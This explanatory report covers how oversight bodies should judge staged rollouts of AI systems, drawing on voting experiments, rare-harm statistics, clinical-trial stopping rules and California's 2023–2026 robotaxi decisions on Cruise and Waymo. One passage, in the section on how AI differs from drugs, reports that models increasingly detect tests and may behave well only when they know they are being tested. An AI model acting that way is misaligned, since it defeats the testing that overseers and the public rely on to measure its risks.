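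In the final vote, about a quarter of the players without a signal voted for the risky project, even though it would lose them 210 tokens on average. Players made this mistake about equally often under both rules. The middle vote gave groups another chance to stop a project before they could adopt it by mistake. They stopped 41 percent of projects when nobody had a signal, 33 percent when one player had one, and 11 percent when two or three did.

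Some of those projects were worth continuing, but a group generally loses more by wrongly adopting a project than by wrongly rejecting one. It loses an expected 270 tokens if it adopts the risky project when only one player has a signal, and 630 if it does so when nobody has one. It loses only 90 if it rejects the project when two players have signals. Together with the adoption rates, these payoffs suggest that, on average, the middle vote made a group lose about 9 tokens by abandoning good projects and save about 23 by avoiding bad ones.

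Freer and colleagues call the students' mistake overoptimism. A dislike of risk or of unequal payoffs cannot explain it, because either would have made unsure players favour the safe project. Players who cared about the whole group would also have voted against a project with only one known winner. But few individuals were consistently overoptimistic, and Freer and colleagues accept that some players may have found the game complicated.

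The researchers also estimated that, even without overoptimism, the theoretically optimal rule would outperform simple majority only if players chose at random no more than 20 percent of the time. They estimated that these students did so about 23 percent of the time. If at least 15 percent of votes were overoptimistic, simple majority would do better however careful the other votes were. Practice improved the final votes but did not close the gap in earnings. In the last five rounds, groups with a middle vote earned about 8 tokens more than the safe project would have paid, and groups without one earned about 1 token less.

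In groups of three, one careless vote can easily change the outcome. A larger committee would cancel out more of its members' random mistakes, but not optimism that most of them shared. The finding is therefore weak evidence for simple majority rule in general, but better evidence against guaranteeing a trial its full term when the body cannot trust its final decision. A body that wants to protect a pilot from early cancellation could reduce the risk of a bad final decision by setting in advance the evidence needed for permanent adoption.

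Hudja's groups gave up too soon, while Freer and colleagues' groups adopted too many bad projects, but the two results are compatible. Freer and colleagues' groups also stopped too often at the middle vote, where the best plan was never to stop. They adopted too many bad projects only at the last vote, when they were no longer deciding whether to continue a trial. The payoffs during the trials also differed. Hudja's players gave up the safe payoff for as long as they continued, while Freer and colleagues' players received nothing until the end under either option, so they gave up nothing while their trial ran.

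### Rare harms

In all these voting games, the informative event is a success. Two other lines of research are more useful for predicting how people will respond to rare accidents.

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) found that people who learn about a gamble from experience act as if rare events were less likely than they are. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development has an online demonstration of this kind of experiment, in which visitors draw outcomes from two gambles as often as they like, without seeing the odds, and then choose one. Small samples explain part of the effect. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a large loss has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss, and may then choose as if it did not exist.

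Denrell and March (2001) described a bias in the other direction, often called the hot stove effect, in which mistaken pessimism about an option lasts longer than mistaken optimism. A learner who drops an option after one bad result collects no further evidence about it, and so never discovers that the result was bad luck. A learner who has been lucky keeps using the option and eventually finds out how good it is.

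Suppose 100 cities start using the same AI system to dispatch ambulances. The system gives each city 1 unit of benefit a month, but in 1 percent of months it causes an accident that does 50 units of harm. The average net benefit is 0.5 units a month, so every city should keep it. After two years, about 21 cities will have had an accident, and their own records will show a net loss. If they drop the system, they will never collect the later results that would show them it is worth keeping.

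Now suppose an accident causes a loss of 200. The system then loses 1 a month on average, so every city should drop it. But after two years, about 79 cities have had only gains and have no reason in their own records to stop.

Underweighting rare events should therefore be the stronger effect while a trial is free of accidents, which for a rare harm is most of the time in most places. The hot stove effect should be stronger after an accident, particularly if the body responds in a way that prevents it from gathering more evidence. Here, more than half of the cities would have had an accident within six years.

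In the experiments in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev found that people choosing between a familiar option and new ones sometimes explored too much and sometimes too little. How much they explored depended heavily on the most frequent result of trying something new. If oversight bodies behave the same way, they would try a system for too long when it usually helps but occasionally does great damage, and too briefly when it usually disappoints but occasionally makes a valuable discovery.

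Cities could reduce both errors by pooling their records. Even if each city stopped after its first accident, after two years they would together have recorded about 21 accidents in roughly 2,100 months of use, enough for a reasonable estimate of the risk. Sharing only news of accidents would be much worse. If all 100 cities stopped after the first accident anywhere, they would have a 63 percent chance of stopping within the first month.

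### From students to officials

Freer and colleagues' participants earned between $10 and $40, and a loser stuck with the risky project gave up the equivalent of $15. With so little at stake, some may have voted carelessly, which would exaggerate the advantage of an extra vote. Participants also had no staff to advise them and no public to blame them for an accident, and they bore any losses themselves.

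Experimenters usually tell participants the starting probabilities and possible payoffs, whereas an oversight body has to estimate both. This added uncertainty could make oversight bodies more reluctant to experiment than student participants are. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people seek out uncertainty up to a point but avoid it when it is particularly high, as it may well be for a new kind of AI.

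None of these experiments involves a loss that lasts beyond the session, so they cannot show how people behave when a mistake could be permanent. In the closest one, by Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), participants gathered costly information before making a choice they could not reverse within the game. Groups using majority rule made especially hasty and inaccurate decisions. People who had to fix the amount of information in advance gathered too much. Those who could decide as they went did better overall, although their accuracy declined the longer they took. The task resembles testing before release more than a trial deployment, but the results suggest that a majority vote gives little protection against a rushed permanent step.

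Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that policymakers revised their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, and took too little account of how precise a result was. Suppose an official expects an AI tutor to raise pass rates by 4 points. A trial that found a gain of 8 would change the official's estimate more than an equally reliable trial that found no gain, and a trial in two schools might count for nearly as much as one in two hundred. Such officials would tend to continue failing pilots and to expand promising ones on little evidence, whereas the students in the single-person experiments tended to stop too soon. But the study measured beliefs, and an official who privately expects a pilot to succeed may still vote to end it after an accident makes the news.

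## What a staged rollout can and cannot reveal

A staged rollout expands use in steps, moving to the next step only if the evidence from the current one meets a condition. The precision of that evidence depends mostly on how many people use the system at each stage. Gradual expansion can be the best policy when deployment is hard to undo. But early stages are usually too small to reveal rare harms, and some harms don't appear until use is widespread.

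### How many users it takes to see a harm

Suppose an AI health adviser seriously injures one user in 100,000. If every user faces the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one such injury in a rollout stage with n users is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is about 1 percent with 1,000 users, 9.5 percent with 10,000, 63 percent with 100,000 and more than 99.9 percent with a million.

The table gives the chance of seeing at least one case of a harm, depending on how common the harm is. The last column gives the highest rate of harm that remains plausible if no case is seen during a stage.

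| Users in the stage | Harm to 1 in 10,000 | Harm to 1 in 100,000 | Harm to 1 in a million | Highest plausible rate after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1 in 330,000 |

The last column uses the rule of three. If p is the true rate per user, the chance of no cases among n users is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least one case would occur more than 95 percent of the time. After 10,000 users without an injury, a rate of 1 in 3,300 is still plausible, which is 30 times the true rate in the example.

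If an AI system injures one in every 100,000 users, the first person injured will be, on average, the 100,000th user, however the company divides up the rollout. Stages help by limiting how many more people use the system before anyone notices the injury and acts on it. If that takes a month, a company that goes straight to 10 million users will have injured about 100 people by then, compared with about one if it had paused at 100,000 users.

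These odds also assume that people can tell what caused the injury. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in a given month anyway, and an AI companion adds one case per 100,000 users. An oversight body would need about 62 million users to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, even if it knew the normal rate exactly. If the harm had no other cause, it would need about 160,000.

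### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

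That figure depends on several assumptions:

- The fleet has no deaths at all. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.
- The regulator wants 95 percent confidence. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent for components, which would take about 64 million miles.
- The benchmark is the 2013 death rate for all motor vehicles, including motorcycles. In 1994 the rate was 1.73, so the standard moves as ordinary cars and roads become safer.
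- Miles driven are the only evidence.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in an exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

A regulator that required a fleet to drive 275 million miles without a death would also block many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with a death rate 20 percent below human drivers' would have only a 9 percent chance of meeting that requirement, and a fleet with half their death rate would have a 22 percent chance.

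Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed when some accidents occur. The last row of the table lists the distance at which a fleet that really is 20 percent safer has an 80 percent chance of proving it.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, and so a rate no higher than human drivers' | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
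| Its own rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When they wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. California's test fleets have recently driven about 9 million miles a year, and at that pace 275 million miles would take about 30 years. A commercial fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day at 25 miles an hour, would cover that distance in one year. Most of the evidence about deaths therefore has to come from cars in public service, as it has with Waymo.

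California's DMV requires only 50,000 miles in each phase of testing. A record with no crashes over that distance rules out only crash rates more than about 30 times the human rate. This testing could expose a very bad system, but the department has to rely on the company's safety case for nearly everything else.

Injuries and minor crashes provide earlier warning because they are more common than deaths. However, a regulator can use them to predict deaths only if it knows how the two are related, and that relationship may differ for driverless cars. A car that rarely scrapes a parked vehicle might still fail badly in an unusual situation at high speed.

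Evidence from simulations and test tracks can reduce the number of miles a fleet must drive, if the regulator has good reason to trust it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with what researchers already knew. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the draft's treatment of prior knowledge as information from before the study rather than as subjective belief. If simulations provided as much evidence as 100 million miles without a death, a fleet would need only another 175 million such miles, but it is difficult to show that simulations provide that much evidence.

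Kalra and Paddock concluded that it may be impossible to establish the safety of driverless cars before the public uses them. They recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, along with regulations that include scheduled reviews from the start. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), cars that go on the road early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but public anger after a crash could also shut down the industry.

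### Looking at results as they arrive

An oversight body can look at the results before a stage ends. In medicine, this is often the job of a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review a trial's results as it proceeds and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop it. American regulations require such a committee only for one narrow class of research, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), and the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a nonbinding draft.

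The committees mainly watch for harm. The FDA Law Blog says they usually review unblinded results, which show who received which treatment, and that having a committee may let a sponsor continue a trial it might otherwise have had to end. OpenAI's safety committee has more formal power because it can halt a release, but a medical committee can compare treated patients with similar patients who didn't get the treatment. A company or regulator can't make that comparison for an AI system unless it withholds the system from some users.

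Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of suggesting that it does. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to 14 percent after five equally spaced looks at the data, 37 percent after 100 and 53 percent after 1,000. An oversight body that checked a dashboard twice a week for a year would look about 100 times. Half of its false alarms would suggest a harm, which might lead to a needless halt, and half would suggest a benefit, which might lead to an unjustified expansion.

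According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks at the data raise the risk of a false alarm to nearly 20 percent. Demanding stronger evidence at each look lowers that risk, and he showed that a threshold of 1.07 percent at each look brings it back to 5 percent.

Statisticians have since devised several schedules of thresholds, called stopping boundaries. The table shows three for a trial with three looks at the data and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Each figure is how improbable a result must be, if the treatment has no effect, before the committee can act on it.

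| Stopping boundary | First look | Second look | Final look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.05% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.27% | 0.27% | 4.8% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but the trial needs more patients if it runs to the end. The other two boundaries allow an early stop only for an overwhelming result, and their threshold at the final look is close to that of a trial with no early looks. A later method lets a committee change the number and timing of its looks, as long as the results don't influence that choice. An oversight body that called an extra review because the latest figures looked bad would break this condition.

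Strict stopping boundaries can also prolong harm, because a dangerous system stays in use while the evidence builds up. If a needless halt would do little damage and the harm from continuing would be severe, an oversight body should accept more false alarms than a drug trial does.

Internet companies have a similar problem when they compare two versions of a service on randomly chosen users, because they can check the results at any time and may not have set an end date. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) proposes acting only when a difference passes the significance test at several checks, which allows a less demanding threshold at each one.

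### Why early successes look too good

Even with a proper stopping boundary, a trial that ends early because the treatment seems to work tends to exaggerate the benefit. For example, if a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a treatment's true benefit by the final analysis, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary lets it stop for benefit after a third of the patients only if the observed benefit is more than 1.8 times the true one.

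Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured the exaggeration in practice. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but had not stopped early. The risk of a bad outcome for treated patients, relative to untreated ones, was on average 29 percent lower in the trials that had stopped early. If the other trials found that a treatment reduced risk by 20 percent, those that had stopped early would typically find a 43 percent reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together showed no statistically significant benefit. The gap was widest when a trial had stopped with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no difference to the gap once they took the number of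 events into account.

The statisticians Berry, Carlin and Connor argued in a letter to the journal that the comparison was circular, because only trials with unusually good results stop early. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that an average of all the trials has little bias, and that leaving out the ones that stopped early would create bias. Bassler's team replied that the exaggeration was still 15 percent, down from 29, when they included those trials in the comparison.

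An oversight body with only one pilot cannot average its results with those of other trials. If it ends the pilot early because the results are excellent, it should expect smaller benefits from wider use than the pilot showed. Likewise, if it halts a system after a cluster of accidents, the accident rate at that moment is probably higher than the system's long-run rate.

### How strict the standard should be

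A regulator can approve something that doesn't work or reject something that does. Making one of these errors less likely makes the other more likely, unless the regulator gathers more evidence. American drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving a useless drug. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what that chance should be to do patients the least harm.

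Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in a working-paper version. They assume that a drug either works or only causes side effects, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. Approving a useless drug harms each patient by c₁, and rejecting a useful one harms each patient by c₂, the burden of the disease under current treatment. On a scale where death is 1, they estimate c₁ at 0.07 for every drug. They estimate c₂ at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

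Once the trial is over, approval does less harm than rejection if the probability that the drug works exceeds

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

The cutoff belief for approval is about 9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 58 percent for prostate cancer. The trial can also do harm, because patients in it may receive an inferior treatment and everyone else has to wait for the result. The best trial would therefore have about 1,030 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,410 for prostate cancer.

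The working paper put the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug at 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. The 2019 article gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent and 1.2 to 1.5 percent. Of the 25 deadly diseases in the working paper, the usual 2.5 percent limit was too strict for 20 and too lax for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. A regulator that applies one standard to every disease will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others, however carefully it chooses the standard.

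The exact percentages deserve less weight because side effects differ greatly between drugs and few drugs have exactly an even chance of working. The model also treats the decision as final, but a regulator that can withdraw a drug has reason to accept weaker evidence.

How sure a regulator should be before accepting an AI system depends on what people would have without it. Take a system that reads X-rays. In a region with no radiologists, wrongly refusing the system might do ten times as much harm as wrongly accepting it, so a regulator should accept it if they are more than 9 percent sure that it works. In a city with plenty of radiologists, a wrong refusal might do half as much harm as a wrong acceptance, so the regulator should be at least 67 percent sure. A single national standard would be too strict for the region or too lax for the city.

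### How AI differs from a drug

Unlike a drug in a trial, most AI models change during their rollout. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month, a million people use each one, and nobody reports a serious harm for a year. The highest plausible rate of harm is 1 in 4 million for the twelve versions combined, but 1 in 330,000 for the current version alone. If a regulator gave each version's record half the weight of the next one's, a clean record of any length would count as less than two months of evidence. Updates also fix faults, so old accidents may make the current version look worse than it is.

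Testing is also less reliable for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues reported, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. A harmful behaviour would then be ten times rarer in tests than in real use. After 30,000 clean tests, the rule of three would seem to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, but the rate in real use could be as high as 1 in 1,000. More tests would not remove this tenfold error. An early stage with real users is more reliable, provided the model doesn't behave differently when it detects monitoring.

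Early users may also differ from later ones. The calculations above treat users as a random sample of the public, but a company often begins with partners it knows. If the main danger is fraud, a trial among 10,000 hospital staff will reveal little about what criminals would do with the system.

Some harms come from how many people use a system rather than from how often it makes a mistake. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same AI system and it makes the same judgement every time, the chance is 20 percent. A trial at one employer would find the same error rate in both cases.

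Harms that need two users can be easy to miss in an early stage. Suppose AI agents that negotiate for their owners sometimes fall into a harmful pattern, but only when they deal with each other. If 1 percent of people have an agent, both sides will have one in only 0.01 percent of negotiations. A harm that would occur 1,000 times a month under full use would then occur about once in ten months, compared with ten times a month if it needed only one user.

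Other harms build up slowly. A million pupils using an AI tutor for one month and 40,000 pupils using it for 25 months add up to the same amount of use, but only the longer trial can show whether pupils lose the ability to work alone after two years. Regulators keep watching drugs after approval partly because drugs can also have delayed effects. But a drug seldom affects people who don't take it, while an AI system that changes how schools teach or employers hire will affect people who never use it.

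### Conditions for moving to the next stage

The rule of three can also guide how fast a rollout should expand. After n users without a serious harm, the rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 3/n, so a next stage with k times as many users could harm about 3k people. Whatever the size of the current stage, a tenfold expansion could harm about 30 people and a doubling about six. However, growing from 1,000 users to 100 million takes 17 doublings but only five tenfold steps, so with a month at each stage, doubling takes a year longer.

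An oversight body also needs a rule for stages in which some harm occurs. Suppose it would accept serious harm to 1 user in 100,000 but not to 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 users, it should expect about one case from an acceptable system and ten from an unacceptable one. If it halts after four or more cases and expands otherwise, it will wrongly halt about 2 percent of acceptable systems and wrongly expand about 1 percent of unacceptable ones.

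No rule works nearly as well with 10,000 users. Even if the body halts after a single case, it will wrongly halt about 10 percent of acceptable systems and wrongly expand 37 percent of unacceptable ones. The body would do better to make the stage larger or longer before deciding, as long as it can still stop the system.

The limit should also reflect how much harm each mistake would do, as in the drug study. If the body expanded only when the stage with 100,000 users produced at most one case, it would wrongly expand 0.05 percent of unacceptable systems but wrongly halt 26 percent of acceptable ones. That limit might be sensible for a system that could cause deaths and has good alternatives, but not for one that treats an otherwise untreatable disease.

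Before the stage begins, the oversight body should set the limit and decide how many times it will review the results. Otherwise, officials who want to expand may find reasons to discount a case that exceeds the limit. The body should also decide how much evidence must come from the current version and how long some users must have used the system. Before each expansion, it should check that it can still withdraw the system, since growing reliance may have made that harder.

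A clean record is much weaker evidence when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If one user in 10 million would use a system to cause a disaster, a stage with a million users would still have a 90 percent chance of passing without a disaster. The first clear evidence from use would be the disaster itself, so the case for expanding has to rest on testing before release and on limits to what the system can do.

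## Robotaxis in California, 2023 to 2026

California let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, greatly expand their driverless taxi services on the same day in August 2023. Cruise lost its permits within eleven weeks, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Waymo kept growing until its cars began driving into freeway work zones, and in November 2026 the state barred it from freeways but let it keep operating on streets. Two agencies oversaw both companies and had to act long before any company had logged enough miles to measure the rarest harms.

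### The vote of August 2023

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. Until then, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo could charge only for rides with a safety driver aboard.

San Francisco's transport and fire officials opposed the change. The fire department had counted more than 50 times that year when driverless cars got in the way of its crews. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, said that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed the cars could make the roads safer.

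The commission had little scope to act on the city's complaint because it shares oversight of robotaxis with the DMV. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the commission mainly checks whether a company holds a DMV permit and insurance and has an adequate plan for protecting passengers. The DMV judges whether the cars are safe in traffic, and it had already issued its permits. Nobody may oppose an application on policy grounds if it follows the commission's existing rules, and the commission dismissed several objections for that reason in 2023.

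Continuing the trial was a sound decision given what the commissioners knew that day. Driverless cars had killed nobody in the city, and the DMV could stop either company at short notice. But removing every limit on fleet size was too permissive, because a blocked fire engine can harm people who have never ridden in a robotaxi, and more cars would block more engines. The commission could have let the fleets grow in steps, allowing each step only if obstructions had fallen. It had no comparison with human drivers that would have justified skipping those steps.

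A week after the vote, a Cruise car got in the way of a fire engine, and the crash injured the car's passenger. The DMV opened an investigation the next day and announced that Cruise would reduce its fleet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise’s driverless cars over safety concerns*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, about half its previous number. The reduction was proportionate to a problem the fire department had already described, and the cars still on the road continued to provide most of the evidence.

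### What the DMV learned from the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was pinned underneath. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. According to the Los Angeles Times, the grounds were that the cars' performance was unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

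The crash revealed a specific fault in Cruise's software, which had misjudged the collision and treated pulling over as the safe response. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to correct the fault, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered roughly 5 million miles, so the chance of such a collision by then was between about 5 and 40 percent. The crash showed that every car in the fleet might do the same thing in the same situation. That was reason enough to stop them until engineers had changed the software, even though a single crash couldn't show that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers overall.

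The DMV said that Cruise had first shown it the video only up to the initial stop. It learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full recording on 13 October, eleven days after the crash. Cruise denied withholding the video. The DMV relied on Cruise for much of what it knew about the cars, so doubt about one report gave it less reason to trust the others. Once a regulator suspects gaps in a company's reporting, a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety, as in the earlier example of a body that hears of only one accident in five.

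Later evidence supports some of Cruise's account. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the whole video over poor internet connections and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that they had intended to deceive anyone. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

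The suspension was justified by what the DMV knew on 24 October. A regulator that cannot trust a company's reports needs to stop the part of the trial that depends on them, however good the cars are. If the car's behaviour had been the only problem, a short halt and a software update might have been enough. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver and told the company what it would have to do to recover the other permits, so the decision remained formally reversible.

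Cruise's suspension turned out to be permanent. The company soon stopped driverless service in other states too, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The business was already losing billions, so the suspension was not solely to blame, but it took away the revenue and the driverless miles that might have kept investors patient. A regulator that halts a service should expect that the company may not survive long enough to resume it.

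The public lost less from Cruise's suspension than it would have if Cruise had been the only company on the road. Waymo had received the same permission in the same vote, and its cars continued to provide evidence about driverless taxis.

### Waymo's two withdrawals from the freeways

Waymo expanded in stages. Its 2023 permission covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula in January 2024, and San José in March 2025. In November 2025, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. Riders near San Francisco City Hall could take a driverless car 45 miles down Route 101 to San José's airport, according to Police1.

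On freeways, Waymo's cars drove at higher speeds and handled construction zones badly. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month. In June, it recalled 3,871 cars that used its fifth-generation driving system, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. The recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter. Waymo told federal regulators that the software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding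 other hazards.

It is unclear how much of the May withdrawal was Waymo's own choice. Engadget calls the pause voluntary, but the DMV later said the November incidents had happened "despite a prior restriction", in the words of CBS News. Stopping was sound either way, because the company had a known fault, workers on foot were exposed to it, and street service could continue while engineers looked for the cause.

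Waymo's return to freeways is harder to judge. The company changed the software and restarted in July, beginning with Phoenix. Restarting in one city was sensible, but whether it was too early depends on how many work zones the new software had passed correctly by then. Suppose the old software had entered one of every 1,000 closed work zones it met. By the rule of three, the new software would have to pass 3,000 without an error before Waymo could be 95 percent confident that it was no worse, and 30,000 to show a tenfold improvement. American law doesn't require federal regulators to approve a recall fix before a company uses it, so the first independent check may come only when a fix fails. In another such case, federal regulators opened an investigation in November 2026 into Waymo's software fix to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, Dnistran reports.

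On 14 August 2026, about two weeks after the freeway restart, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's service in further parts of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. It also argued that cities should have a say. Twenty-nine other groups and individuals, including disability advocates and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, supported the expansion. The commission ruled the agency's objections out of scope, as it had done with similar ones in 2023.

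The approval was reasonable for city streets, where the freeway fault mattered less. But the DMV had approved the wider area in November 2025, before anyone knew of the work-zone fault, and the commission's staff had no authority to reconsider road safety in August 2026. An expansion could therefore take effect after months of bad news without either agency having to review it first, though the DMV could still have intervened on its own initiative.

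### The order of 11 November

On 5 November, three cars running the new software entered the closed construction zone on Route 101, failing in the same way as the old software had. The DMV closed the freeways to Waymo six days later, citing a danger to construction workers from "recurring incursions", according to Kelety. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated in a statement quoted by Potter.

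Reports disagree about whether the highway patrol incident of 6 November, on Interstate 280, contributed to the ban. Dnistran calls it unrelated, but the DMV cited the incident when it announced the restriction. The finding of an imminent hazard mentions only construction zones, but Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will then decide whether freeway service can resume. By 18 November, it had given no timetable.

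The three cars on Route 101 ran closely related software and met the same closure, so they provided less evidence than three independent mistakes would have. That the incursions had resumed after a fix was stronger evidence. In May, the DMV could reasonably have thought that Waymo had found the cause and would correct it, but in November it knew that the company's diagnosis, fix or testing had been inadequate.

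The absence of injuries was weak evidence of safety, because even 15 incursions without an injury would be consistent with a chance of up to 18 percent that the next one would injure somebody. A car entering a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people, and riders had another way to travel. The restriction was therefore sound given what the DMV knew. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed it as a firmer response than regulators had given before, according to WFTV (2026).

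He also said the restriction hurts both Waymo and riders, because airport trips are a large part of what robotaxis could earn and reaching San Francisco's airport on surface streets is slow. These losses grow the longer the restriction lasts. A sound restriction could become too strict if Waymo produces good evidence and the department takes many months to review it.

Waymo went further than the order and also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars there ran the same kind of software, so road workers in Arizona faced much the same danger as those in California. The decision was prudent, but it left no freeway passenger service anywhere to provide evidence of how the cars were performing. Other states had little public information to act on, because the order became public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

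### What the crash record shows

Waymo's strongest argument for expansion is its crash record. It now claims 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, in addition to the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes mentioned earlier. Press reports of these figures omit the number of miles they are based on and their margin of error.

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The paper compared Waymo's crashes, taken from reports that companies must file with federal regulators, with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Because such crashes were rare, the 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with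 the data, was wide, from 39 to 99 percent. The estimate was more precise for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96 percent less common, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent.

A separate study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo reached a similar conclusion. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, it found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have produced. Claims depend less on what a company chooses to call a crash. However, Waymo took part in both studies and supplied the mileage. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate was falling, but this compares the company only with its own past.

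The crash rate for human drivers is also uncertain. Robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes, but many people never report theirs to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. A higher estimate makes robotaxis look safer by comparison. This matters less for serious crashes, which rarely go unreported.

None of these results shows how often the cars kill people. A California State Assembly committee paper puts Waymo's driving from 2023 onwards at 61.5 million miles. At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths on average over that distance, with a 51 percent chance of causing none.

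The results are even less informative about freeway work zones. The record of 56.7 million miles ends in January 2025, ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. The studies also count only crashes or insurance claims, so they omit cases where a car speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone.

A good average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a robotaxi has 80 percent fewer crashes than a human driver on ordinary roads but ten times as many in closed work zones, which make up one mile in every thousand. Over all its miles, it would still have 79 percent fewer crashes. Waymo and the DMV could therefore both be right, Waymo about its average record and the DMV about the freeways.

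### The case for expanding sooner

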